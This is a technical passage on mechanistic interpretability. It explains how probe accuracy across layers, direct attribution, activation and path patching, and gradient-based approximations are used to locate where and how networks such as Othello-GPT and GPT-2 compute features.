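Wong, Hazineh and colleagues, and Nanda and colleagues all trained a fresh probe for each depth. The alternative is to train one probe and apply it everywhere. The two methods can give quite different curves. Suppose a network stores a feature along the first axis until layer 5, where some component cancels it there and writes it along the second axis instead:

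| | Stream if true | Stream if false | Fixed probe, trained after layer 3 | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 3 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| After layer 5 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50% | 100% |

The fresh probes' curve is flat, so the feature stays linearly readable at every depth. The fixed probe's curve falls to chance, so the feature is no longer readable along that probe's direction. Together, the curves show that the feature has moved to a different direction. The flat curve alone would give no sign of the move, and the falling curve alone could suggest that the network had discarded the feature.

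Splitting a probe's reading into contributions from different components requires projecting them all onto a single direction. If the network represents the feature along a different direction before the end point, the projection will miss some of the earlier layers' contributions or give them the wrong sign. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes from different layers of Othello-GPT had similar directions, so the problem may be small in that model. Even so, a probe trained after layer 6 gives many squares scores that rise and fall from layer to layer. The network's estimates for those squares may be changing, or the probe may simply fit the earlier layers badly. Training new probes on those layers would help distinguish the two explanations.

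### What the inference assumes

A typical inference from a plateau appears in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026). Its probes classify prompts by the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme for ranking questions by the kind of thinking they demand. Accuracy rises over the early layers and then stays stable, so the paper concludes that deeper layers appear to represent an estimate the model has already made. This kind of conclusion depends on four premises:

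1. The probe reads the feature and does not compute it.
2. A gain in accuracy between two depths reflects work on the feature between them.
3. A plateau means that the work is over.
4. Later components read the feature from that depth.

### Does the probe compute the feature?

A probe that computes part of the answer itself raises the accuracy curve, but it moves the end point only if its contribution varies with depth. If it adds five points of accuracy at every depth, the plateau begins in the same place.

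Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure that contribution. A control task gives each word an arbitrary label, so every occurrence of "cat" might be labelled a verb. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For labelling parts of speech, they found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks and similarly accurate.

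One could plot selectivity rather than accuracy against depth. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which probes language models for people's ratings of words, reports both the most selective layer and the most accurate one. However, accuracy on a control task also depends on the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is to memorise a label for each word. This is easier at depths where the probe can readily tell words apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose own probe scored 74 per cent on a control task, also questions whether the probe alone explains such a score.

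A fall in accuracy on the control task could move the circuit's measured end point. Suppose accuracy on the real task stays at 95 per cent from layer 4 to layer 8, but accuracy on the control task falls from 60 to 40 per cent because the identity of individual words fades. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, rises from 35 to 55 points. This would suggest that the circuit is still working, even though the feature is no easier to read at layer 8 than at layer 4.

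This premise is well supported for Othello. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the original Othello-GPT and compared its probes' accuracy with several baselines. The linear probe for mine, yours and empty closed 92 to 96 per cent of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy, depending on the baseline.

### How can accuracy rise at all?

It may seem odd that accuracy can rise with depth, because a deterministic network cannot add information about its input. Let $Y$ be the board and $X_\ell$ the residual stream at all positions after layer $\ell$. The data-processing inequality says that

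$$I(Y; X_{\ell+1}) \le I(Y; X_\ell)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The moves determine the board, so the embeddings already contain everything there is to know about it.

Part of the explanation is that a probe reads only one position, while the inequality covers all of them together. The embedding at move 20 contains nothing about the first 19 moves. Attention heads bring that information over from earlier positions, so position 20 gains information even though the network as a whole does not. Nanda and colleagues' probe for empty squares was 76.8 per cent accurate before the first attention block and 98.9 per cent accurate just after it.

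The rest of the explanation is that information can be present in a form that a linear probe cannot use. Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message about an opponent's plans. It has high mutual information with the plans, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear probes. Let $h_0$ be the lowest average error, measured in bits, with which any member of the family can predict $Y$ without seeing $X$, and let $h_X$ be the lowest error once it sees $X$. The usable information is the improvement:

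$$U_{\mathcal{V}} = h_0 - h_X$$ If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a text does so.

Suppose the residual stream at one position contains two random bits, $a$ and $b$, and the feature is their exclusive or, $a \oplus b$. The two bits determine the feature, so the mutual information between the stream and the feature is one bit. But the best linear probe, trained in the usual way, gives a probability of one half for all four combinations, so the information usable by linear probes is zero. If an MLP then writes $a \oplus b$ along its own direction, the usable information rises to one bit, while the mutual information does not change.

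The choice of probe family also affects the end point. A probe with a hidden layer could compute $a \oplus b$ from the two bits before the MLP runs, so its curve would plateau earlier. Linear probes are a reasonable choice because every component first reads the residual stream through a linear map. But an MLP layer can also compute $a \oplus b$ from the two bits, so a later MLP might be able to use the feature before it is linearly readable.

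### Gains from other sources

The probe's accuracy can also rise after the network has finished computing the feature. A component might remove an unrelated signal that was interfering with the probe, or a downstream component might write something that happens to help. Nanda's "blank" probe, for example, picked up some of the network's predictions. If the network computed emptiness with a few errors and then began to predict legal moves, those predictions could raise the probe's accuracy, and the plateau would begin later than the layer where the circuit for emptiness ends.

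A probe can also become less accurate even when no component serves to erase the feature. Wong explains the decline after layer 5 this way. One neuron in that layer's MLP responds when F2 is empty, F3 is theirs and F4 is mine, and it raises the logit of F2. The direction for that logit overlaps with the directions for the colours of E3 and D4, so the neuron disturbs the readings for those two squares whenever it promotes F2. Wong thinks such overlaps make the board less readable late in the network. An accurate board may also be unnecessary by then.

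A peak followed by a decline is common in language models too. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) probed seven models that use different kinds of attention for information they had to retrieve from earlier in the text. Probe accuracy typically peaked in the middle layers. The tolerance rule still gives an end point for a curve like this, but later layers may not contain an equally good copy of the feature.

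### Work that a plateau can hide

A probe's accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary each activation falls. Suppose each of the first three layers adds 1 along the "mine" direction for my discs and −1 for the opponent's. The values along that direction after successive layers are 1, 2 and 3 for my discs, and −1, −2 and −3 for the opponent's. A probe is perfectly accurate after layer 1, so the circuit seems to end there, even though layers 2 and 3 contribute two thirds of the final value.

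Measuring the margin, or how far the activations are from the boundary, would reveal this. Reblitz-Richardson uses a related measure called critical noise, the smallest amount of random noise that must be added to a layer's activations to push a two-way probe below 60 per cent accuracy. When a language model was fine-tuned on three different collections of text, probe accuracy at the best layer was always between 74 and 75 per cent, but average critical noise ranged from 5.63 to 7.38. Networks can therefore differ in how robustly they encode a feature even when probe accuracy is nearly the same.

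Comparing this measure across depths requires accounting for the size of the activations. In the same work, activations in late layers were about eight times as large as in early ones, so a fixed amount of noise disturbed them less. Late layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise, but the ratio shrank to about 2 after rescaling. Similarly, if the whole stream in the toy example grows threefold while the reading grows from 1 to 3, normalisation cancels the growth, and a later component receives no stronger signal than before.

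In Wong's model, the probe for empty squares is nearly perfect by the end of the first attention block, yet one attention head in layer 2 mainly writes whether the square D5 is empty. The probe's direction for D5 alone accounts for more than half of the variance in the head's output. The head might be strengthening the feature, restoring something that layer 1 disturbed, or it might be redundant. A researcher who discarded every component after the probe's accuracy plateaued would leave this head out of the circuit.

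### Averages over squares and moves

A single curve for the board averages over dozens of features and every stage of the game. In Othello-GPT, each layer represents the filled squares very accurately up to some move and less accurately after that. A circuit might therefore end at a given layer for move 10 but not for move 40.

To see what averaging does, suppose 80 per cent of the test positions are early in the game, and the network reads their boards perfectly from layer 3 onwards. The other 20 per cent are late in the game:

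| Layer | Early positions | Late positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 88% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 94% | 98.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a tolerance of 2.5 points, the average places the end of the circuit at layer 4. But the early boards are complete at layer 3, and the late ones still have errors on 12 per cent of squares at layer 4. A test set with more late positions would also change the answer. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021) describes a similar problem with expected layers in BERT. Some predictions require more of the surrounding text than others, which partly explains why one task seems to come later than another.

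The layer where the circuit ends probably also differs between squares. A disc in a corner can never flip, because no line of discs can enclose it. Whether it belongs to the current player therefore depends only on which player moved there, and Nanda and colleagues found heads in the first layer that attend only to one player's moves. In principle, the network could finish computing the corners almost as early as the empty squares. A disc near the centre may flip many times and should take longer. Researchers can check this by applying the tolerance rule separately to each square and each range of moves, and should do so before attributing the colour of one square to particular heads.

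Tenney and colleagues found that BERT usually resolves lower-level features, such as parts of speech, before higher-level ones. But the order can differ in individual sentences, even at a single position, because BERT can use information about who did what to whom to settle a word's part of speech.

### No sharp boundary

The idea of an end point suggests that the network first computes the board and then uses it. In Othello-GPT, the two stages overlap. Nanda and colleagues applied the unembedding after each layer to see which move the network would predict if it stopped there:

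| Layers completed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal top predictions (%) | 21.5 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The same test on an untrained network gave 85.6 per cent, so Othello-GPT has made considerable progress towards legal moves after one layer, long before the board is complete. Some of this progress may come from simple rules, such as that a legal move must be next to a filled square, rather than from the partial board. But the largest relative improvement occurs in layers 6 to 8, after the board has become highly accurate, as expected if the finished board matters most.

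*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper. Several layers gradually fill in a model of the world, and several use what is already there to add to it or to make predictions. On this view, a single layer can be a convenient place to read the world model, but no single layer separates the part of the network that writes the model from the part that reads it.

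*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) found that a small transformer trained on an artificial language also improved its next-token prediction gradually across the second half of its layers. Because the language had known rules, the researchers could calculate the best possible prediction and measure how far each layer was from it. This is a better standard than the highest point on the network's own curve, because a flat curve well below the best possible value might mean that the probe is too simple rather than that the network has finished.

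### Editing one layer at a time

Interventions provide a second estimate of where the circuit ends. The researcher changes the feature after one layer, lets the rest of the network run normally, and repeats this for each layer. The edit should work once the upstream circuit has written most of its result, as long as later components haven't yet read the feature. Edits made before or after that range may fail.

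In the earlier example, the first three layers each add 1 along the "mine" direction. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 then reads the sign. Negating the coordinate at different depths has these effects:

| Edit after layer | Coordinate after the edit | Coordinate that layer 5 reads | Does the edit work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | Yes |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | Yes |
| 4 | −3 | −3 | Yes |
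| 5 | −3 | 3 | No |

The probes put the end point at layer 1. The edits begin to work at layer 2, which is closer to the true end point, layer 3. Setting the coordinate to zero would be even more informative. If it were set to zero after layer 1, it would climb back to 2, the amount the circuit still had to write. In a real network, later components might also help restore the coordinate, so the recovery would give only an upper limit on how much the circuit had left to write.

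In Othello-GPT, the two estimates roughly agree. Nanda's edits worked best after the fifth layer (layer 4, counting from zero), though some had to be made earlier, and the network sometimes had not finished computing the board by that point. Hazineh and colleagues' single-layer edits, averaged over 50 games, also worked mainly in the middle layers and failed in the last two.

The failure after the eighth layer is not very informative, because only the unembedding remains and no later component could compute legal moves from an edited board. The same is true of their one-layer network, where edits also failed, so that result doesn't show that shallow networks fail to use a board they could have used. The failure after the seventh layer is more informative, because a full layer of heads and neurons still follows. It suggests that those components no longer depend much on the board at that position,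 which counts against the premise that later components read a feature wherever it remains readable.

In Othello-GPT, the best place to read the computed colour of a typical square seems to be after the fifth or sixth layer. The probes are at least 99 per cent accurate there, and the edits suggest that later components still use the board. Reading the colour after the seventh or eighth layer would add almost no accuracy and include more of what the network writes while choosing its move.

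## Attributing the end point to components

Once researchers have a direction and an end point, they can ask which components wrote the feature. The residual stream at the end point is a sum, so the probe's score there is a sum too, and every component has a share of it. Let $d$ be the probe direction and $x$ the stream at one token position after layer $\ell^*$, where the circuit ends. Then

$$d\cdot x = d\cdot e + \sum_{\ell\le \ell^*}\Big(\sum_h d\cdot a_{\ell h} + d\cdot m_\ell\Big)$$

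where $e$ is the embedding, $a_{\ell h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. (Bias terms add a constant that is the same for every input.) If the circuit in Othello-GPT ends after layer 6, the sum has 55 terms: the embedding, 48 heads and six MLP layers. Calculating these terms is direct attribution onto a probe. The better-known version, direct logit attribution, uses a token's unembedding direction in place of $d$.

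### Splitting heads and MLP layers

Each share splits further. At position $t$, a head gives a weight $A_{tj}$ to every position $j$ up to $t$ and adds up what it copies from them. If $\hat x_j$ is the normalised stream at position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output weights, then

$$d\cdot a = \sum_{j\le t} A_{tj}\,\big(d\cdot W_{OV}\,\hat x_j\big)$$

Suppose a head attends to three moves with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and what it copies from them projects onto $d$ as 4, −1 and 0. The moves contribute 2.0, −0.3 and 0, so the head's share is 1.7, and only the first move adds to it.

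An MLP layer's share splits by neuron. If neuron $n$ has activation $g_n$ and output vector $w_n$, then

$$d\cdot m = \sum_n g_n\,(d\cdot w_n)$$

The factor $d\cdot w_n$ depends only on the weights, so researchers can list the neurons that could write a feature before running the network on any game. The activations then show which of those neurons wrote it on a given input.

### Where the split stops being exact

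All of this is exact for a probe on the raw residual stream. For a probe on the normalised stream, as for logits, we have to hold the normalisation scale fixed. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) splits a head's effect on the logits into a direct and an indirect part, and leaves out layer normalisation because a first-order approximation of it works well.

Tracing the attribution one step further back is approximate for any probe. Suppose a neuron has a large share and we want to know which earlier components made it fire. With the scale fixed, the neuron's input is a sum of their contributions, but its output is a nonlinear function of that sum. Suppose the neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and two heads contribute 3 and −2 to $z$, giving an output of 1. Removing the first head would lower the output by 1, and removing the second would raise it by 2. The heads' individual effects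 are therefore 1 and −2, which add up to −1, although together the heads produce an output of 1.

Attention heads raise a similar problem. With the attention weights fixed, a head's output is linear in the normalised vectors it copies from. But the weights depend on earlier components through the queries and keys, so an attribution that holds the weights fixed leaves out how those components affect where the head attends.

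### Four components, two of which cancel

In an invented network, four components write along the probe direction. Head C reads head A's output and writes the negative of that output. Neuron D fires only if head B has written something.

| Component | Direct share | Fall in the score if removed |
|---|---|---|
| Head A, layer 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Head B, layer 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Head C, layer 2 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
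| Neuron D, layer 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The shares add up to the probe's score of 3.5. Head A has the largest share, but removing it would not change the score, because C would then have nothing to cancel. The whole score depends on head B, even though its share is the smallest positive one, because D would be inactive without it.

The shares would be the same if C wrote −3 for a reason unrelated to A, but removing A would then lower the score by 3. Direct attribution cannot distinguish the two networks because it measures only what each component wrote, not what caused the component to write it.

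The shares also don't show redundancy. A component that would take over if D failed has a share of zero as long as D works. Some of GPT-2's Backup Name Mover Heads behave roughly this way.

### A head that later heads erase

Trained networks can contain something like head A. Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components do "memory management", clearing directions in the residual stream so that other components can reuse them. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model.

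They followed the output of one head in the first layer. If $b$ is that output and $x$ the stream at some later depth, the ratio

$$\frac{x\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

measures how much of $b$ is still there. It stayed close to 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction to $b$, and together they removed about 91 per cent of it. To check that these heads were responding to $b$, the researchers subtracted it from what the six heads read as values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91.

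This made direct logit attribution misleading. The researchers wrote four prompts whose most likely next token matched the direction of the head's output, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to direct attribution, the head raised the logit of "bottom" relative to "top". But when they replaced the head's input with activations from unrelated text, its attribution hardly changed, so it could not have been using anything about the cupboard. The attributions of other heads that had scored highly changed a great deal under the same test.

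Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, so their result doesn't show how common erasure is. Erasure is also less of a problem for a probe partway through the network than for logits. With a probe just after the second layer of GELU-4L, this head's share would reflect output that later components can read, because the erasing heads come later. Erasure that happens before the end point, as with heads A and C, remains a problem. A simple precaution is to compare a component's share on inputs with and without the feature. If the share is the same on both, the component doesn't distinguish them, however large the share is.

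### Patching with the probe's score as the metric

Activation patching includes the indirect effects that direct attribution leaves out. Researchers usually measure the result as a difference between two logits, but for a circuit that ends at a probe they can use the probe's score. They need a clean input $c$ that has the feature and a corrupted input $r$ that lacks it. Let $u(c)$ and $u(r)$ be a component's outputs in the two runs, and $s(r)$ the probe's score on the corrupted run. The effect of patching the component is

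$$\Delta_u = s\big(r \mid u \leftarrow u(c)\big) - s(r)$$

This tests whether the clean output is enough to bring the feature back. Patching from corrupted to clean instead tests whether that output is necessary.

Since the component's output goes straight into the sum, its effect has two parts:

$$\Delta_u = d\cdot\big(u(c)-u(r)\big) + \text{indirect effect}$$

The direct part is the difference between the component's shares on the two inputs, which can be calculated without patching. The indirect part is the resulting change in what later components write, up to the end point. Neurons in the last layer before the end point have no indirect part, so direct attribution and patching give exactly the same result for them.

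Patching takes a lot of compute because each component requires its own forward pass. Testing every head and neuron in the first six layers of Othello-GPT at one position would take 12,336 passes for each pair of games, although each pass could stop at the end point.

Path patching tests a single connection. To find out whether component $v$ uses what $u$ wrote, the researcher changes only $u$'s contribution to $v$'s input, lets $v$ recompute its output, and inserts the result into the corrupted run:

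$$\Delta_{u\to v} = s\Big(r \mid v \leftarrow v\big(x_v + u(c)-u(r)\big)\Big) - s(r)$$

Here $x_v$ is the stream that $v$ reads in the corrupted run. Later components respond to the change in $v$, but none of them receives the change in $u$ directly. The test of the erasing heads in GELU-4L used the same method, except that it set the earlier head's output to zero and changed only the value inputs. When the receiver is the probe itself, path patching reduces to the difference in direct shares.

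Every connection needs its own pass. The first six layers of Othello-GPT contain 960 pairs of heads in different layers, or 2,880 connections if queries, keys and values count separately.

Patching one component at a time can also mislead, because backups can hide the component's effect. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) show this in *Slaying the Hydra*, using the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. Under ordinary patching, the Name Mover Heads had an effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, so the backups looked far more important. The researchers then patched varying sets of heads while holding some later heads at their original values to stop them from compensating. Averaged over many such choices, the effect was 1.16 for the Name Movers and 0.60 for the backups.

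If a researcher holds *every* later component at its original value, only the direct path to the readout remains, and patching again gives the difference in direct shares. Direct attribution leaves out how later components respond to a change, so it misses indirect effects and backups don't affect it. This is a good reason to use both direct attribution and patching. A component with a large direct share and a small patching effect may have a backup, or something may be erasing its output.

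### Gradient approximations

Attribution patching replaces thousands of patched runs with one linear approximation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes estimating the effect of a patch as

$$\Delta_u \approx \big(u(c)-u(r)\big)\cdot \nabla_u s(r)$$

The gradient $\nabla_u s(r)$ gives the rate at which the score changes with each entry of the component's output. A single backward pass computes it for every component, so the procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates that the procedure takes about 30,000 times less compute than patching each head at each position.

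When the metric is a probe's score, its gradient with respect to $u$ is $d$, from the direct path, plus terms for the paths through later components. The estimate is exact for the direct path and approximate only for the other terms.

The approximation can fail badly where the network is strongly non-linear. Suppose a patch raises a ReLU neuron's input from −1 to 3, which raises its output from 0 to 3. At the corrupted input the neuron is off and its gradient is zero, so the estimated change is also zero. Nanda considers missing such a component worse than a false alarm, because the method is meant to narrow down a search, and real patching can rule out false alarms afterwards. In his experience the estimates are decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and poor for large ones, such as a whole residual stream.

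A common improvement uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the two inputs:

$$\Delta_u \approx \big(u(c)-u(r)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{Z}\nabla_u s(r_k)$$

In the run $r_k$, the input embeddings are a fraction $k/Z$ of the way from the corrupted input to the clean one. If the ReLU neuron's input moves in five equal steps, it takes the values −0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 and 3. The gradient is 0 at the first value and 1 at the other four, so it averages 0.8. Multiplying this by the input's total change of 4 gives an estimate of 3.2, close to the true change of 3 in the neuron's output. A slower variant interpolates the activations of each layer separately.

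Both methods also work for connections. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes edge attribution patching, which multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

| Method | Cost for one pair of inputs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | 2 forward passes | Omits indirect effects |
| Activation patching | 1 forward pass per component | Backups can hide effects |
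| Path patching | 1 forward pass per connection | As above, with many more passes |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | Assumes the network is linear near the corrupted run |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | Grows with $Z$, the number of steps | Still an approximation |
| Integrated gradients, activations | Grows with $Z$ times the number of layers | Still an approximation |

### How the methods compare

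The best evidence on these methods comes from the circuit track of MIB, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. All its circuits run from tokens to logits, so it tests how well the methods score components but not how well they work with a probe. For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's edges to all of them. It runs each circuit with the edges outside it patched from a counterfactual prompt, and measures faithfulness as a ratio, where 1 means that the right answer outscores the wrong one by the same margin in the circuit as in the full model.

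Two scores summarise the resulting curve. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better, and a circuit can improve it by overshooting the model. These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 |
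|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| The same, mean values in place of counterfactual ones | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.69 |

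Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients over inputs do best overall. Surprisingly, exact patching did well on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen-2.5. It did worse still on a small model that the researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, scoring 0.28 where attribution patching scored 0.73. On this scale, 1 means that every true edge outranks every other edge, and 0.5 is the score expected by chance. The researchers had to use fewer examples for exact patching, which may explain some of its poor results. But even a perfect measurement of each edge's individual effect need not predict the effect of changing thousands of edges together.

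Two other rows partly reflect how the benchmark works. Counterfactual values beat mean values partly because the benchmark tests circuits with counterfactual values. Nodes score poorly partly because including one node counts as including all its outgoing edges, which makes a circuit of nodes look large. This is a reason to prefer edges for a compact diagram, but it doesn't show that scores for heads and neurons are inaccurate.

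Three teams submitted eight further methods in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that many matched or beat the strongest baselines, but it names no clear winner and does not compare running times. One submission resampled the training examples and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. It had the best or equal best CMD on several tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 its CMD was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 of plain attribution patching. Another submission averaged the scores of four methods. Its paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), claims the lowest CMD and the highest CPR. The official results support the CPR claim, but the submission had the lowest CMD on only one of the three model-task combinations it entered.

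The largest reported gain since then comes from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which learns its scores. The method starts every component's score at zero. It then repeatedly draws a random circuit size, partly patches the components that currently score too low to fit in a circuit of that size, and adjusts all the scores to preserve the model's answer. Training over all sizes at once produces a single ranking. Arora, Acharya and colleagues report that the method leads the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

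An average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits overshoot the model's preference several times over. Such circuits are useful for finding components that promote an answer, but they do not behave much like the model. Arora and colleagues point out that overshooting at some sizes can hide failures at others, and that even a random ranking scores about 0.25 because the largest circuits contain most of the network.

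Vaidyanathan and colleagues find substantial overshoot in that method's circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2. Their method, JuntaLearner, scores sets of heads together, moving from large sets to smaller ones, and they report a better CMD for its circuits than for the released Matryoshka circuits. Both papers introduce new measures on which their own methods do well, so an independent comparison would be valuable. Still, their results, like those for exact patching, suggest that scoring components one at a time is a limitation worth removing.

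All these methods need pairs of prompts that differ in the right way. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this requirement by using several paraphrases of each prompt. They average the gradients of the task loss with respect to the weights over each prompt's paraphrases. They then use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions that these averages share within each layer, and rank heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. They report results comparable to or better than edge attribution patching and its variants on twelve tasks in two small models. In Othello, different orders of moves that lead to the same board could serve as paraphrases.

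### Masks that isolate a variable

Circuit probing starts from a hypothesis about a variable the network might compute, instead of a score for each component. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, reason that if part of a layer computes a variable, its outputs should fall into groups according to that variable's value. They freeze the network and train a mask over the neurons of one attention or MLP block. The training rewards outputs that point in similar directions when the variable has the same value and in different directions when it doesn't. It also penalises the mask for keeping many neurons.

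The result is then tested in two ways. The first test picks one output at random for each value of the variable and checks whether new outputs lie closest to the one that shares their value. The second removes the masked part from the network and measures what the network can no longer do.

In one experiment, a one-layer transformer learned to compute $a^2-b^2$ modulo 113. It could have computed $a^2$ and $-b^2$ and added them, or computed $a+b$ and $a-b$ and multiplied them. Circuit probing found parts of the attention block that compute the squares, but found none that compute $a+b$ or $a-b$. This negative result matters because if a mask were flexible enough to find any variable, finding the squares would not be evidence that the model computes them.

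In another experiment, a transformer learned two tasks that both depend on $a$ modulo 29. One also needs $b$ modulo 31, and the other also needs $c$ modulo 23. Removing the circuit for $a$ destroyed performance on both tasks. Removing the circuit for $b$ destroyed performance on the task that needs it, while the other task kept some of its accuracy, and the reverse held for $c$. A non-linear probe had also decoded the irrelevant variable on each task, which on its own would have suggested that the network computes variables it doesn't need.

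Lepori and colleagues also apply the method to grammatical agreement in GPT-2. The method's main drawback for a feature like the Othello board is that each mask covers one block, but the board takes several layers to compute. The removal test also assumes that the masked neurons do nothing else, which Lepori and colleagues say is unlikely to be completely true.

### Ranking heads by the variety of their outputs

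Another route needs neither a score for the output nor labels for a variable, at least to begin with. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, runs a network on many examples, collects a head's outputs at one position, and calculates how many directions they spread over. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of outputs, the participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

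A head that writes along the same direction for every input has a ratio of 1, and one that writes equally along ten directions has a ratio of 10. Xu sums the ratio's excess over 1 across training checkpoints, which favours heads whose output depends on the input for a sustained period.

A high total shows only that a head does something varied. A screening step therefore keeps the heads whose attention to the positions the task requires is at least 50 times what uniform attention would give. For an induction head, the required position is the one just after the previous occurrence of the current token. The final step removes all the selected heads at once and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

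The clearest result comes from a model with 51 million parameters that learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Four of its 128 heads stood out because their participation ratios rose sharply. Removing all four cut accuracy from 84.3 to 15.1 per cent, while removing four other heads from the same layer left it at 84.7. Removing any one of the four left accuracy at 59.6 per cent or higher, so testing heads one at a time would have understated their importance. When Xu trained the same architecture from other random seeds, different heads stood out.

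The evidence is weaker for larger models. Xu reports that a small induction circuit is necessary in every model tested, but three models of about a billion active parameters scored only 1.0 to 4.8 per cent on the synthetic test before any heads were removed. The weakest gave 20 correct answers out of 2,000. In a GPT-2-style model that started at 16.1 per cent, removing six top-ranked heads cut accuracy to 0.85 per cent, while removing random heads cut it to 10.6 per cent. But three of the six were previous-token heads rather than induction heads.

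The recipe covers only attention heads, and its screening step requires knowing which positions a relevant head should attend to. These are easy to identify when the model is copying a word. In Othello, the colour of a disc may depend on moves scattered throughout the game, so the right attention pattern would be much harder to specify in advance.

### From scores to a circuit

Turning a ranking of components into a circuit requires a cutoff. In the example with four components, keeping the largest effects from patching works better than keeping the largest shares from direct attribution. B and D have the largest positive patching effects, and together they produce the full score of 3.5. If we instead kept the largest direct shares until they accounted for, say, 80 per cent of the probe's score, the circuit would contain only head A, which accounts for 86 per cent of the score even though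 removing it changes nothing.

Researchers must also decide whether to keep components with negative scores, which suppress the feature. Ranking by absolute value keeps them, while ranking by signed value leaves them out. The 2025 submission that resampled its training examples also combined the two rankings, filling a fixed proportion of the circuit with the components with the highest positive scores and choosing the rest by absolute value.

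Trying several thresholds is better than defending one. MIB uses ten circuit sizes, and a researcher working with a probe can plot how much of the probe's score returns as the circuit grows. Xu chose the cut-off of 50 on one model, then checked it on others. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, it selected three heads, but the full effect required six.

The choice of baseline affects how components rank. For direct attribution, the natural baseline is a component's average share over many inputs. Suppose a head adds 3.2 to the "mine" score of a square when the disc is mine and 2.8 when it is the opponent's. Its raw share is large, but relative to its average of 3.0, it contributes only +0.2 or −0.2.

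For patching, the baseline is the corrupted input. To find out how Othello-GPT computes that the disc on C4 is mine, we should use a corrupted game in which the disc on C4 belongs to the opponent. If C4 is empty instead, components that only detect whether the square is filled will also score highly.

The last step is to compare the chosen components with random ones. The random components should come from the same layers, as in Xu's recipe, because removing heads from some layers does more damage than removing them from others. Several random draws are better than one. The researcher can also check the probes for other squares. This is similar to a measure by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that subtracts the damage to other tasks from the damage to the intended one. If removing the supposed circuit for C4 lowers the scores for every square equally, its components probably support the whole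 board rather than C4 in particular.

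## Tracing circuits through Othello-GPT, layer by layer

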